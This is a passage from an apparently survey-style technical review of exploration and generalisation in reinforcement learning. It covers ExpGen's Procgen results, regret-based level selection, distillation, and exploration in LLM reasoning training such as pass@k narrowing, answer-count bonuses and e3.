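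Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a reward is easy to memorise because it leads the agent to one specific behaviour in each training level. An agent that explores has to go everywhere, and its behaviour contains no information about where the rewards were. Theory supports this explanation by linking better generalisation to policies that depend less on the details of their training data. Zisselman and colleagues leave open whether exploration is also less sensitive to differences in how the levels work.

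Their other argument is about invariance, which means training a policy to ignore details that shouldn't matter, such as colours. Explore-Go's implicit data augmentation has a similar aim. But an agent in a maze can't ignore the walls, since the right route depends on them. Zisselman and colleagues tested an extreme case by hiding the walls and the goal, so that the agent saw only its own position. These observations contain almost nothing specific to a level. A recurrent agent still solved about 85% of its 128 training mazes, by working out from its own movements which maze it was in and recalling the route. In new mazes, it did no better than a random policy.

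### Results on Procgen

Zisselman and colleagues tested ExpGen in the usual easy setting, with ten runs per game. They also built a version that replaces the PPO agents in the ensemble with IDAAC agents, which are trained to ignore irrelevant features. The table shows test scores in nine of the 16 games.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
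| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 37.0 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Completing a level of maze or heist earns 10 points, so ExpGen's average scores mean it solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new heist levels. The heist result stands out because plain PPO does no better than random play there.

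ExpGen with PPO was less impressive in other games. It did worse than plain PPO in plunder and leaper, and far worse than IDAAC in bigfish and plunder. Zisselman and colleagues write that ExpGen substantially outperforms LEEP in all games, but their table has LEEP slightly ahead in leaper. Using IDAAC agents in the ensemble removed most of these weaknesses. One of the two ExpGen versions had or tied for the highest score in eight games. Four other methods had the highest scores in the remaining eight. PPG, a relative of PPO that trains its policy and value function in separate phases, led in five of those. Zisselman and colleagues also say that all current methods fail in dodgeball, but EDE, published in the same year, scored far higher there.

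ExpGen helped most in different games from those where exploring during training seemed to help. Explore-Go's only possible gains on Procgen were in bigfish, plunder and starpilot, and EDE failed in heist. These comparisons come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the two kinds of exploration address different failures. Exploring during training can teach an agent what to ignore, while exploring at test time can help when the agent has misread something that matters to the task. Procgen's scoring also suits exploration in maze and heist, because an agent that wanders before finding the goal scores as much as one that goes straight there.

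### What the explorer contributes

Several tests in maze show that the trained explorer matters more than the ensemble.

| Method | Maze test score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| Ensemble, random action on disagreement | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 6.6 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 8.2–8.3 |

Zisselman and colleagues also tried replacing the ensemble with a single policy trained on a mixture of both rewards, β × exploration reward + (1 − β) × game reward. Of the five values of β and several discount factors they tried, the best setting, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, beat PPO but not ExpGen. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth about a thousandth of its full value, so even the best single policy hardly planned ahead.

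In most games, though, exploration can't contribute much to ExpGen's results. Zisselman and colleagues chose how many of the ten policies must agree for each game, and in 12 of the 16 games they chose one or two. With a threshold of one, any policy's choice counts as agreement, so the explorer has almost no role. They don't report using held-out levels to choose the thresholds, so the scores may be slightly optimistic.

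ExpGen also uses much more training data than its competitors. Each network trains for 25 million steps, so ten reward-seeking policies and one explorer need about 275 million, compared with 25 million for PPO. Zisselman and colleagues reply that more steps wouldn't have helped the other methods. IDAAC's test scores in maze and jumper peaked at around 25 million steps and did not improve by 100 million. The ensemble with random actions is a better control, because it used about 250 million steps and still scored only 6.2. Some of ExpGen's training may be unnecessary, since an ensemble of four scored 8.0 in maze, and training four policies and the explorer would take about 125 million steps.

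### Learning from people who had to explore

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind ExpGen to human demonstrations. It uses behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy a demonstrator's actions, but hides part of the task from the demonstrators so that they have to explore. In the maze task, these players saw only the area around them, while ordinary players saw the whole level. The network received the full image in both cases, so the two training sets differed only in how people had behaved.

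| Demonstrations from 100 maze levels | Number | Total steps | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, more data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Restricted view | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The extra length of the restricted-view demonstrations therefore doesn't explain the difference. The score of 6.37 is still modest, since Procgen's usual scale puts an agent trained without seeing the screen at 5.

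The effect was larger on a physical robot arm that had to fit pegs into matching holes. People operated the arm remotely to demonstrate two shapes, a square and a star, and the robot then tried two new ones. After ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded on 20% of attempts with a plus-shaped peg and 17% with an ellipse. When software hid the hole from the demonstrators, the rates rose to 100% and 96%. With moderate visual noise added to their view instead, the rates were 96% and 79%. With heavy noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot's rates fell to 21% and 54%.

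Zisselman and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the copied policy can be than the best policy for each task. Part of this limit grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I is how much information about the particular task the demonstrator uses. Halving I therefore reduces that part as much as doubling m, as long as the demonstrator can still solve the tasks. The derivation assumes a finite set of actions, so it applies to the games but not the robot.

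Exploring at test time may not have caused all of the improvement in these experiments. Demonstrators with a restricted view also visited more states. In the peg task, they turned the arm through an average of about 25% of a full circle per attempt, compared with 14% for demonstrators with an unrestricted view. The network may have done better because it trained on more varied situations, as Weltevrede and colleagues argue for Explore-Go. The robot also improved on the two shapes it had trained on, which suggests that it had learned to recover from small errors. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need varied training data from demonstrators who always knew the solution.

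*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) looks more directly at what an agent can learn from its own failures. It introduces SCOUT, a robot policy that updates an internal estimate of its situation after each attempt. A policy that drew a new action each time needed 1.67 times as many attempts as SCOUT. The difference is like that between guessing clothing categories at random and eliminating them one by one. However, SCOUT runs an optimisation during the test, which goes further than ExpGen and comes close to breaking the zero-shot rule against further learning.

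### When a mistake can't be undone

A wrong turn in a maze wastes a few steps, but exploring in other settings may break a robot or injure someone. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which applies the epistemic POMDP to learning from a fixed dataset, notes that even the best policy under uncertainty may have to accept some loss from exploring at test time.

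Whether an agent should explore after deployment depends on how much it could lose by exploring and how much it could gain from what it learns. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely. One button gives a reward of 1 in A and −2 in B, a second button gives −2 in A and 1 in B, and doing nothing gives 0. An agent with memory can press one button, infer the environment from the reward, and press the correct button from then on. It loses 0.5 on average on the first press but gains 98.5 on average over 100 steps. If a wrong press gives −1,000 instead of −2, the same strategy loses 400.5 on average, so the agent should do nothing.

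ExpGen explores whenever too few policies agree, regardless of the possible damage. The explorer learns to avoid moves that end the episode, because they also end its bonuses, but this doesn't protect against damage that lets the episode continue. In their 2023 paper, Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding an ensemble that estimates the advantage of each action. If these estimates agreed that an action was much worse than average, the agent would avoid it.

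They did not test this safeguard, which has an obvious weakness because ExpGen explores in unfamiliar states, where its advantage estimates are least reliable. If the agent never fell off a ledge in training, the estimates may not reflect the danger.

Research on irreversible mistakes takes nearly the opposite approach and treats unfamiliarity as a reason for caution. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can either act, with no limit on how much it might lose, or abstain for a safe, known reward. The paper proves that any algorithm that always acts in the first round, whatever it observes, can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best policy. It proposes that the agent abstain when its inputs look unfamiliar.

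Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, instead let the agent ask a mentor for help and apply the answers to similar states. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average loss per step relative to the best policy and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero over time. Unlike ExpGen, their agent keeps learning after deployment and needs a mentor who can answer before it acts.

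## What other ways are there to train on more states or more contexts?

Explore-Go keeps the training contexts fixed and trains the agent in more of their states. A designer who controls the simulator can also change the contexts, the images or the way the agent learns from them. These methods differ in what they add to training and in how much the designer must know beforehand.

### More levels

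The obvious remedy for an agent that overfits to 200 levels is to train it on more levels, although it may need 10,000 or more, as in CoinRun and some Procgen games. Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents on CoinRun, each with a training set of a different size. One agent's set was so large that it played about two million different levels. Larger sets reduced overfitting, and because all nine agents trained for the same number of steps, the improvement came from more varied levels rather than more training.

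In supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. But Cobbe and colleagues found that in many Procgen games, the training score rose with the number of training levels once that number passed a certain threshold. They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which what the agent learns on some levels helps it with others. The network also has to be large enough. Larger networks generalised better, and a small network that researchers often use for Atari almost completely failed to learn the games.

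When a program can generate levels on demand, adding more takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to train on only 200. In other settings, each new context may be expensive. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, by Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, gives the example of complex robots, which take a lot of engineering work and costly hardware to build.

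Domain randomisation creates more training contexts by varying a simulator's settings. The designer has to decide which settings to vary and how widely. The agent learns to maximise its average return over these contexts, but a policy can achieve a near-perfect average while failing in every context of a rare kind.

### Choosing levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. If the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 levels, a mouse that always runs to that corner fails so rarely that its failures have almost no effect on training. This is a milder form of the CoinRun problem, where the coin was always at the right end.

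Regret measures the same failures differently. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the difference between the best possible return in that level and the return the policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

With a reward of 1 for the cheese and no discounting, the mouse's average regret is only 0.001, but its regret in the one unusual level is 1. Minimax regret training therefore replaces the fixed distribution of levels with an adversary that picks the levels where the policy has the most regret. The policy then learns to make even this worst case as small as possible:

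min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ), where Λ is a distribution over levels

An adversary that only looked for low returns could choose impossible levels, from which the agent learns nothing. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because even the best policy scores nothing there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the wrong goal there while scoring clearly below the best possible return for the right goal. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose that training finds a policy within ε of the optimum. They prove that, with returns between 0 and 1, maximising the average return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal after deployment whenever α ≤ ε. Under minimax regret, a policy within ε of the optimum falls at most ε short of the best possible return, on average, in any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.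 The first result shows only that this failure is possible, and the second requires an adversary that can produce the distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them.

Practical methods only approximate this adversary. Robust Prioritized Level Replay keeps a buffer of the levels where the policy's estimated regret is highest. In some rounds, it estimates regret on new levels from the generator. In others, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their estimates. ACCEL extends this method by making small random edits to levels in the buffer to create similar ones.

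The researchers compared both methods with domain randomisation in three grid-world games, varying α, the share of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods coped with 1%, and some with less. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but these results show that a small share isn't always enough.

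The method's weak point is its estimate of regret, since the best possible return is usually unknown. The standard estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level instead. In the third game, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the distinguishing levels have many keys but few chests. The agent is unlikely to get a high return in these levels by chance, so the method can underestimate the regret of a mouse that plays badly. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. With the exact best return, which the researchers computed for each maze, ACCEL did well in all three games at every non-zero α they tested. Better exploration might therefore find higher returns and so improve the choice of levels, but they did not test this.

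When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create some. A designer can use regret to identify which contexts deserve more practice, but something still has to generate those contexts. Exploration could not have generated them here, because the mouse can't move the cheese to another part of the maze.

### Altered images

Image augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring, adds variety to the training data without new levels. It requires computation but no extra environment steps, and it can produce images the agent could never encounter, as in Park and colleagues' method for handling visual changes.

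The designer has to know which changes leave the correct action unchanged. In Four Rooms, rotating the whole image by 90 degrees, agent included, is harmless, because "turn left" means the same whichever way the agent faces. Mirroring the image would swap left and right turns. In the coloured cross, where the actions are up, down, left and right, even a rotation would make the original action wrong. Recolouring is harmless in the cross but not in the Frozen T-Maze, where the signal's colour is the only clue to the correct goal.

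Exploration doesn't require this knowledge. An exploring agent can discover from the reward that colour matters in the Frozen T-Maze and that it doesn't in the cross. However, exploration takes extra steps and yields only states that the environment allows, whereas a designer who knows that colour is irrelevant can add as many new colours as needed. The two methods can also be combined. In Finger Turn, Explore-Go improved an agent that already trained on cropped images.

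### Calculating what would happen in nearby contexts

Some designers have equations for how the environment works, such as one relating a pendulum's motion to gravity. Chapman and colleagues use such equations to turn experience from one context into approximate experience from others.

Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which states that a Q-value equals the expected reward plus the discounted Q-value of what comes next. The context-enhanced Bellman equation has the same form:

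Q_CE(s, a, c) = E[R_CE + γ Q_CE(s′, a′, c)]

Here the rewards R_CE and the transitions to s′ are straight-line approximations around the training context c₀. For deterministic environments, a procedure called context sample enhancement applies them to each recorded transition. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and reached s′. For a new context c₀ + Δc, the program calculates

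new next state = s′ + (∂T/∂c) Δc

new reward = r + (∂R/∂c) Δc + (∂R/∂s′)(∂T/∂c) Δc

T gives the next state and R gives the reward. The last term is there because the context also changes where the agent ends up, which may change the reward.

A one-dimensional version of their simplest test shows how accurate this is. The next state is s′ = s + a + c, and the reward is s′ × c. In the training context c₀ = 0.2, an agent at s = 0 that takes the action a = 0.5 reaches s′ = 0.7 and receives a reward of 0.14.

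| Δc | Calculated reward | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The approximation's error quadruples when the distance from the training context doubles. Chapman and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the error in the Q-values also quadruples, if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the context and the discount factor isn't too close to 1. They also show that a policy that is nearly optimal for the approximate Q-values is nearly optimal for the true ones.

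The experiments mainly compared context sample enhancement with local domain randomisation, which trains on real simulator episodes from nearby contexts and therefore has exact data. In a pendulum task, both methods consistently beat ordinary SAC as gravity and the target position varied, and context sample enhancement did much better than local domain randomisation for some of the more extreme targets. On a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed, the two methods performed similarly and beat ordinary SAC at most speeds, although ordinary SAC did best at the highest ones. In the cheetah task and a similar one with a four-legged robot, the context changed only the reward, so these tasks do not test performance under unfamiliar physics.

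The method requires the agent to observe the context and the program to have the derivatives for every transition. Even with that information, it doesn't suit Four Rooms, because moving a doorway by one cell turns an open path into a wall, and a linear approximation can't capture that change. But where good equations exist and simulating new contexts takes a lot of computation, the method can replace those simulations.

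### Working out a hidden context

Often nobody can measure the context. A walking robot usually has no direct reading of how slippery the floor is, but it can tell from how its feet slide. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, build this kind of inference into the world-model agent DreamerV3. Their method, DALI, adds a network that reads the most recent observations and actions and summarises them as a short list of numbers, z. It learns by minimising the error of a prediction,

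‖o_next − f(o, a, z)‖²

where o is the current observation, a is the action and f predicts the next observation. A ball falls faster under stronger gravity, so a summary that reflects gravity makes the prediction more accurate. DALI still trains on contexts from domain randomisation, but gives the agent a better way to tell them apart. It keeps updating the summary during a test episode without changing the networks' weights.

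In one task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Röder and colleagues varied gravity from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal in training and from 0.1 to 2 times normal in the test. They also varied the length of the string. In the other task, they varied gravity and motor strength for a two-legged walker. The table shows scores outside the training range, averaged over the middle half of the results. The maximum score is 1.

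| Task and input | DreamerV3 with domain randomisation | DreamerV3 given the true context | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, measurements | about 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball in cup, images | about 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, measurements | about 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Every method scored above 0.9 in both tasks when tested within the training range. However, domain randomisation failed badly in the ball task when test conditions were far outside that range. DALI reduced this drop in score but did not come close to eliminating it.

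Surprisingly, DALI could beat agents that received the true gravity and string length. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents overfitted to the exact values they saw in training. DALI did not always win, though. On the walker task with images, it scored 0.76, while an agent with the true context scored 0.78. The table also uses a different version of DALI for each task. An additional training objective helped with the ball but hurt in most of the walker tests, and someone facing a new task wouldn't know in advance whether to use it.

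To see what the summary contained, the researchers changed one of its eight numbers and used the world model to predict a swing. In the prediction, the ball moved as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger, so the summary had captured something physically meaningful, although that one number combined string length and gravity.

### Letting a trained agent supply the labels

None of these methods solves the problem of wrong targets, which arises when a DQN agent trains on states it has explored but whose values it can't yet estimate accurately. One solution is to label the states with an agent that has finished training. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) does this with policy distillation, in which a new student network learns to copy the policy of a trained teacher network.

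For a teacher that assigns probabilities to actions, the student minimises

(1/n) Σ_s ‖π_student(· | s) − π_teacher(· | s)‖²

over a fixed set of n states. The target for each state is simply what the teacher would do there. It doesn't depend on how anyone reached the state, which action they took or what the student expects to happen next, so errors can't spread through bootstrapping. The student also receives a target for every action. The passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues received targets only for the actions in their data, which may explain part of why they failed even with the active agent's targets.

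If the teacher was never trained in a corner of the grid, its labels there may still be wrong, and the student will learn the same mistakes. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore used Explore-Go agents as teachers in Four Rooms. These agents had trained on many more states than an ordinary PPO agent.

Earlier researchers had found that a student can sometimes generalise better than its teacher. To explain when, Weltevrede and colleagues analyse an idealised problem in which all contexts are transformed versions of each other, such as rotations, and the right action is the same in each. A network that trains on some of the rotations will not necessarily treat the others the same way. Different networks make different errors on unfamiliar inputs, though, so averaging several students cancels some of them. The shortfall of such an ensemble in new contexts is at most

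A × (κ C₁ + C₂ / √N)

where N is the number of students, κ measures how far the test contexts can be from the nearest training context, and A, C₁ and C₂ are constants for the given problem. More students reduce the second term, but only wider coverage reduces the first. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, a smooth environment and a teacher that is optimal in training.

They tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a central target from a shoulder position somewhere on a circle. The shoulder was at two, four or eight evenly spaced positions in training, and could be anywhere on the circle in the test. With four training positions, any test position is at most 45 degrees from the nearest one, which gives κ = 2 sin(22.5°) = 0.77.

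| Training positions | κ | Students | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 |

Training returns were about 1.17 throughout. A single student with eight positions did better than a hundred students with four, so coverage mattered more than ensemble size.

These extra positions were new contexts, which exploration could not have provided. In a second version, the arm's starting pose also varied. Weltevrede and colleagues kept the same four contexts but added runs of the teacher from other poses. The test return rose from 0.39 to 0.48 when the added poses completed the pattern of rotations, and to 0.49 when they were random. More varied data from the same contexts therefore helped, and the designer didn't need to know about the symmetry. But the gain was modest, and the teacher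 had trained on the full range of contexts, so its labels were better than one can normally expect.

The Four Rooms test was more realistic. The teachers trained on the usual 200 layouts and had an average return of 0.92 in those and 0.74 in new ones. The students learned from three sets of 500,000 states:

- states from the teacher's ordinary runs
- states from the teacher's runs after an exploration phase, as in Explore-Go
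- an equal mix of the teacher's ordinary runs and runs by a pure exploration policy

Students trained on either of the more varied sets got significantly better returns in new layouts than students trained on the teacher's ordinary runs. Ten students did better than one on every set, and ten trained on the Explore-Go states clearly outperformed the teacher. Collecting those states took about a million steps, or 12% of the teacher's training budget. Each student took about ten minutes to train, compared with two hours for the teacher.

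The mixed set also provides some evidence about the importance of targets. Weltevrede and colleagues trained other students on the same states by behavioural cloning, which meant copying the actions in the data. Half of those actions came from an explorer that wasn't looking for the goal, and these students did considerably worse than those that learned from the other sets. The same exploratory states were useful when the teacher labelled them, so whether extra states help or hurt can depend on the targets. However, copying an explorer's actions is a much cruder mistake than learning a slightly inaccurate value, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm DQN's errors do.

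The results also do not show that distillation can replace Explore-Go, because both the teacher and the best-performing data relied on Explore-Go, and the Four Rooms experiments did not include a teacher trained by ordinary PPO. The two methods are better seen as successive stages, in which exploration first produces a competent teacher and then the states used to train its students.

### When to choose exploration

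Exploration makes the most sense when new contexts are scarce, the agent can safely move around in the existing ones, and the designer doesn't know which details the agent should ignore. If a generator can supply thousands of levels, using it is simpler. If all the training contexts share the same misleading pattern and no action can break it, another source of variety is necessary. Most of these methods can be combined.

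| Method | What it adds | What the designer needs | Main extra cost | Failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More levels, domain randomisation | New contexts | A generator or adjustable simulator | Creating contexts | Overfitting to a few contexts |
| Regret-based level selection | More practice in revealing contexts | A generator that can produce them, and correct rewards | Steps to estimate regret | Wrong goals that rarely cost reward in training |
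| Image augmentation | Altered observations | Changes that preserve the right action | Computation | Reliance on irrelevant visual details |
| Context sample enhancement | Calculated transitions | The context and derivatives | Computation | Small, smooth changes in physics or goals |
| DALI | An estimate of the context | Varied training contexts | An extra network | Hidden changes in physics |
| Distilled ensembles | Reliable labels and averaged policies | A competent teacher | More data and several students | Wrong targets and errors of single networks |
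| Explore-Go | New reachable starting states | An effective exploration policy | Discarded steps | Narrow data and patterns that other reachable states break |

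## Does exploration help language models generalise to new tasks?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve these models on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and usually receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

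*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is all the text so far and each action adds a token. Each problem is a context, and its prompt is the starting state. A partial solution can also serve as a starting state, since the model could have written it. The model can't change the problem, so every new problem is an unreachable context. Exploration mostly means variety among the attempts a model samples. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this variety comes mainly from choosing tokens at random, and a temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens appear.

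The test problems below are new in a weaker sense than the test tasks in Four Rooms. They were not used in the reinforcement learning, but the models had already been trained on enormous amounts of text, which may have included similar problems.

### How training narrows a model's answers

Many of these studies use GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 5%. Both earn the same reward, but training reinforces A six times as often. As A becomes more likely, the model tries B less and may eventually stop using it.

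This narrowing lowers the entropy of the model's token choices, which is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a 99% chance. Researchers call a steep, lasting fall entropy collapse, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces it mainly to updates that reinforce tokens from successful answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps, by which time it had stopped exploring.

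A single success rate can hide this loss, so researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Here is a made-up example with two problems.

| | Success per attempt, problem 1 | Success per attempt, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models they started from solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

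In their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They also tested six training algorithms on 821 new problems from the same collection. With every algorithm, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 42 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. The base model could therefore already solve many problems that the trained models usually got wrong.

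Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model's lower entropy was only part of the cause, because raising its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

Later results show that the narrowing depends on the model and the training method. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models were tested on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its lead over its base model as the number of attempts grew, but a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. Both trained models solved more logic puzzles than their base models, on a type of puzzle that was probably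 rare in their pretraining data. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 above the base model's by building a curriculum around the limits of what the model could solve. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore describe common training methods of the time, rather than a limit on reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding unusual answers

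Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that training a model with GRPO on questions it could solve also made its answers to unsolved questions less varied. When every attempt at a question fails, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, but the answers to that question can still change because the model uses the same network for all questions. Generalisation was harmful here because the loss of variety spread to questions where the model still needed to explore.

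They tried to counter this with a count-based bonus for final answers. The bonus is the usual 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question during training. Counting whole solutions would be useless because a model rarely writes the same one twice, but it gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. Keeping separate counts for each question avoids the problem that made global bonuses fail in games with many maps.

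With this bonus, the models solved more training questions but did not consistently improve on four sets of test problems. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers hurt generalisation. One attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong, but the bonus still rewards second and third attempts. The researchers then subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, for example, an answer earns a positive bonus until its count reaches four and a negative one after that. This version improved test scores for both models they trained, and in most settings it had the best pass@k for every k from 1 to 32.

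Another version ignored history and penalised answers repeated within the same batch. It explored less over the course of training, but the trained model gave more varied answers. In eight attempts at an unsolved question, the model gave 5.4 different answers on average, compared with 4.8 after ordinary training.

An exploration bonus can't reinforce a solution that the model never samples. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. A bonus for high entropy made the model's output increasingly random without helping it solve more of these problems. Optimising pass@k directly didn't help either. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), however, reports substantially better pass@k on a range of benchmarks after adding a capped entropy term to the advantage. The studies differ in the form of the bonus and the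 difficulty of the problems. Both results would make sense if bonuses can preserve alternatives the model already has but are a poor way to find solutions far beyond its reach.

### Learning to gather information

Exploration can also take place within one episode, as in ExpGen, when an agent needs more information before it can act well. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, trained a language model to do this. Two of the authors, Yiding Jiang and Zico Kolter, had also developed EDE. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of text-based tasks:

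- guessing games: twenty questions, guess my city, Wordle and Mastermind
- grid games: Battleship and Minesweeper
- conversations: customer service and murder mysteries
- reasoning from experiments: working out the rule of a cellular automaton, and finding which of several buttons pays out most often

For most groups, the model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) made 20 attempts at each task, at a high temperature to vary them. It first learned to imitate 17,181 successful attempts. It then trained on 5,260 pairs, each with the fastest success at a task and a randomly chosen worse attempt, and learned to make the better one more likely. Training therefore favoured efficient exploration, without any bonus for novelty.

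The average success rate on new tasks from all ten groups rose by 47% in relative terms. A stricter test left a whole group out of training. After training on only the other nine groups, the model's success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% on the button task, in which it presses buttons 20 times and then names the best one. It also improved on the other left-out groups that Tajwar and colleagues highlight, though only minimally on Mastermind.

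Some of the gain on the button task may have come from following instructions better, because an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure. Training the same model on 100,000 ordinary chats made it worse at all the tasks, so general practice at conversation does not explain the results. On a standard version of the button problem, PAPRIKA's advantage over the original model shrank as the number of buttons increased.

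### Reasoning for longer than in training

A reasoning model can explore while working on a single problem by trying an idea, checking it and starting again if it fails. Its earlier text serves as a memory of what it has ruled out. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested whether a model that learns to search this way can benefit from more tokens than it had in training. Most of the open models they examined gained almost nothing on AIME 2025 when their token limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000.

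Their method, e3, has three ingredients. The first is a model that is better at checking answers than at finding them. If each guess is wrong with probability p and the model always recognises a correct answer, then k independent guesses all fail with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8, the chance of failure falls from 80% with one guess to 11% with ten. A model that can't check its guesses gains little from making more of them. In a multiplication task where the model rarely checked its work, using 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%. After the researchers taught it to check, it improved much more with extra tokens.

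The second ingredient is learning from failures as well as successes. Training on a wrong answer lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ends the answer. Some of that probability shifts to tokens that continue the answer, for example with another check. When the researchers removed the updates from wrong answers, entropy collapsed and the number of checks stopped growing.

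The third is a curriculum that raises problem difficulty and the token limit together. A short limit on hard problems penalises long searches that might have succeeded, while a very long limit makes training noisy. Setlur and colleagues therefore trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. The table shows the model's results on AIME and on HMMT, a university-run competition for school students.

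| Test | Attempts | Original model | After e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 35.5% | 43.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 32 | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 1 | 22.2% | 24.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 32 | 54.9% | 56.1% |

The trained model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit. This worked better than forcing a model to continue by inserting the word "Wait" into its reasoning. The model did not lose coverage as Yue and colleagues describe, but there is little evidence that it gained any. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a rise of two percentage points represents less than one problem.

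### Starting from partial solutions

The closest counterpart to Explore-Go is a method that starts some training attempts partway through a solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the basic reason for doing this. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. If it starts after the eighth step, it succeeds in 9% of attempts and has something to learn from.

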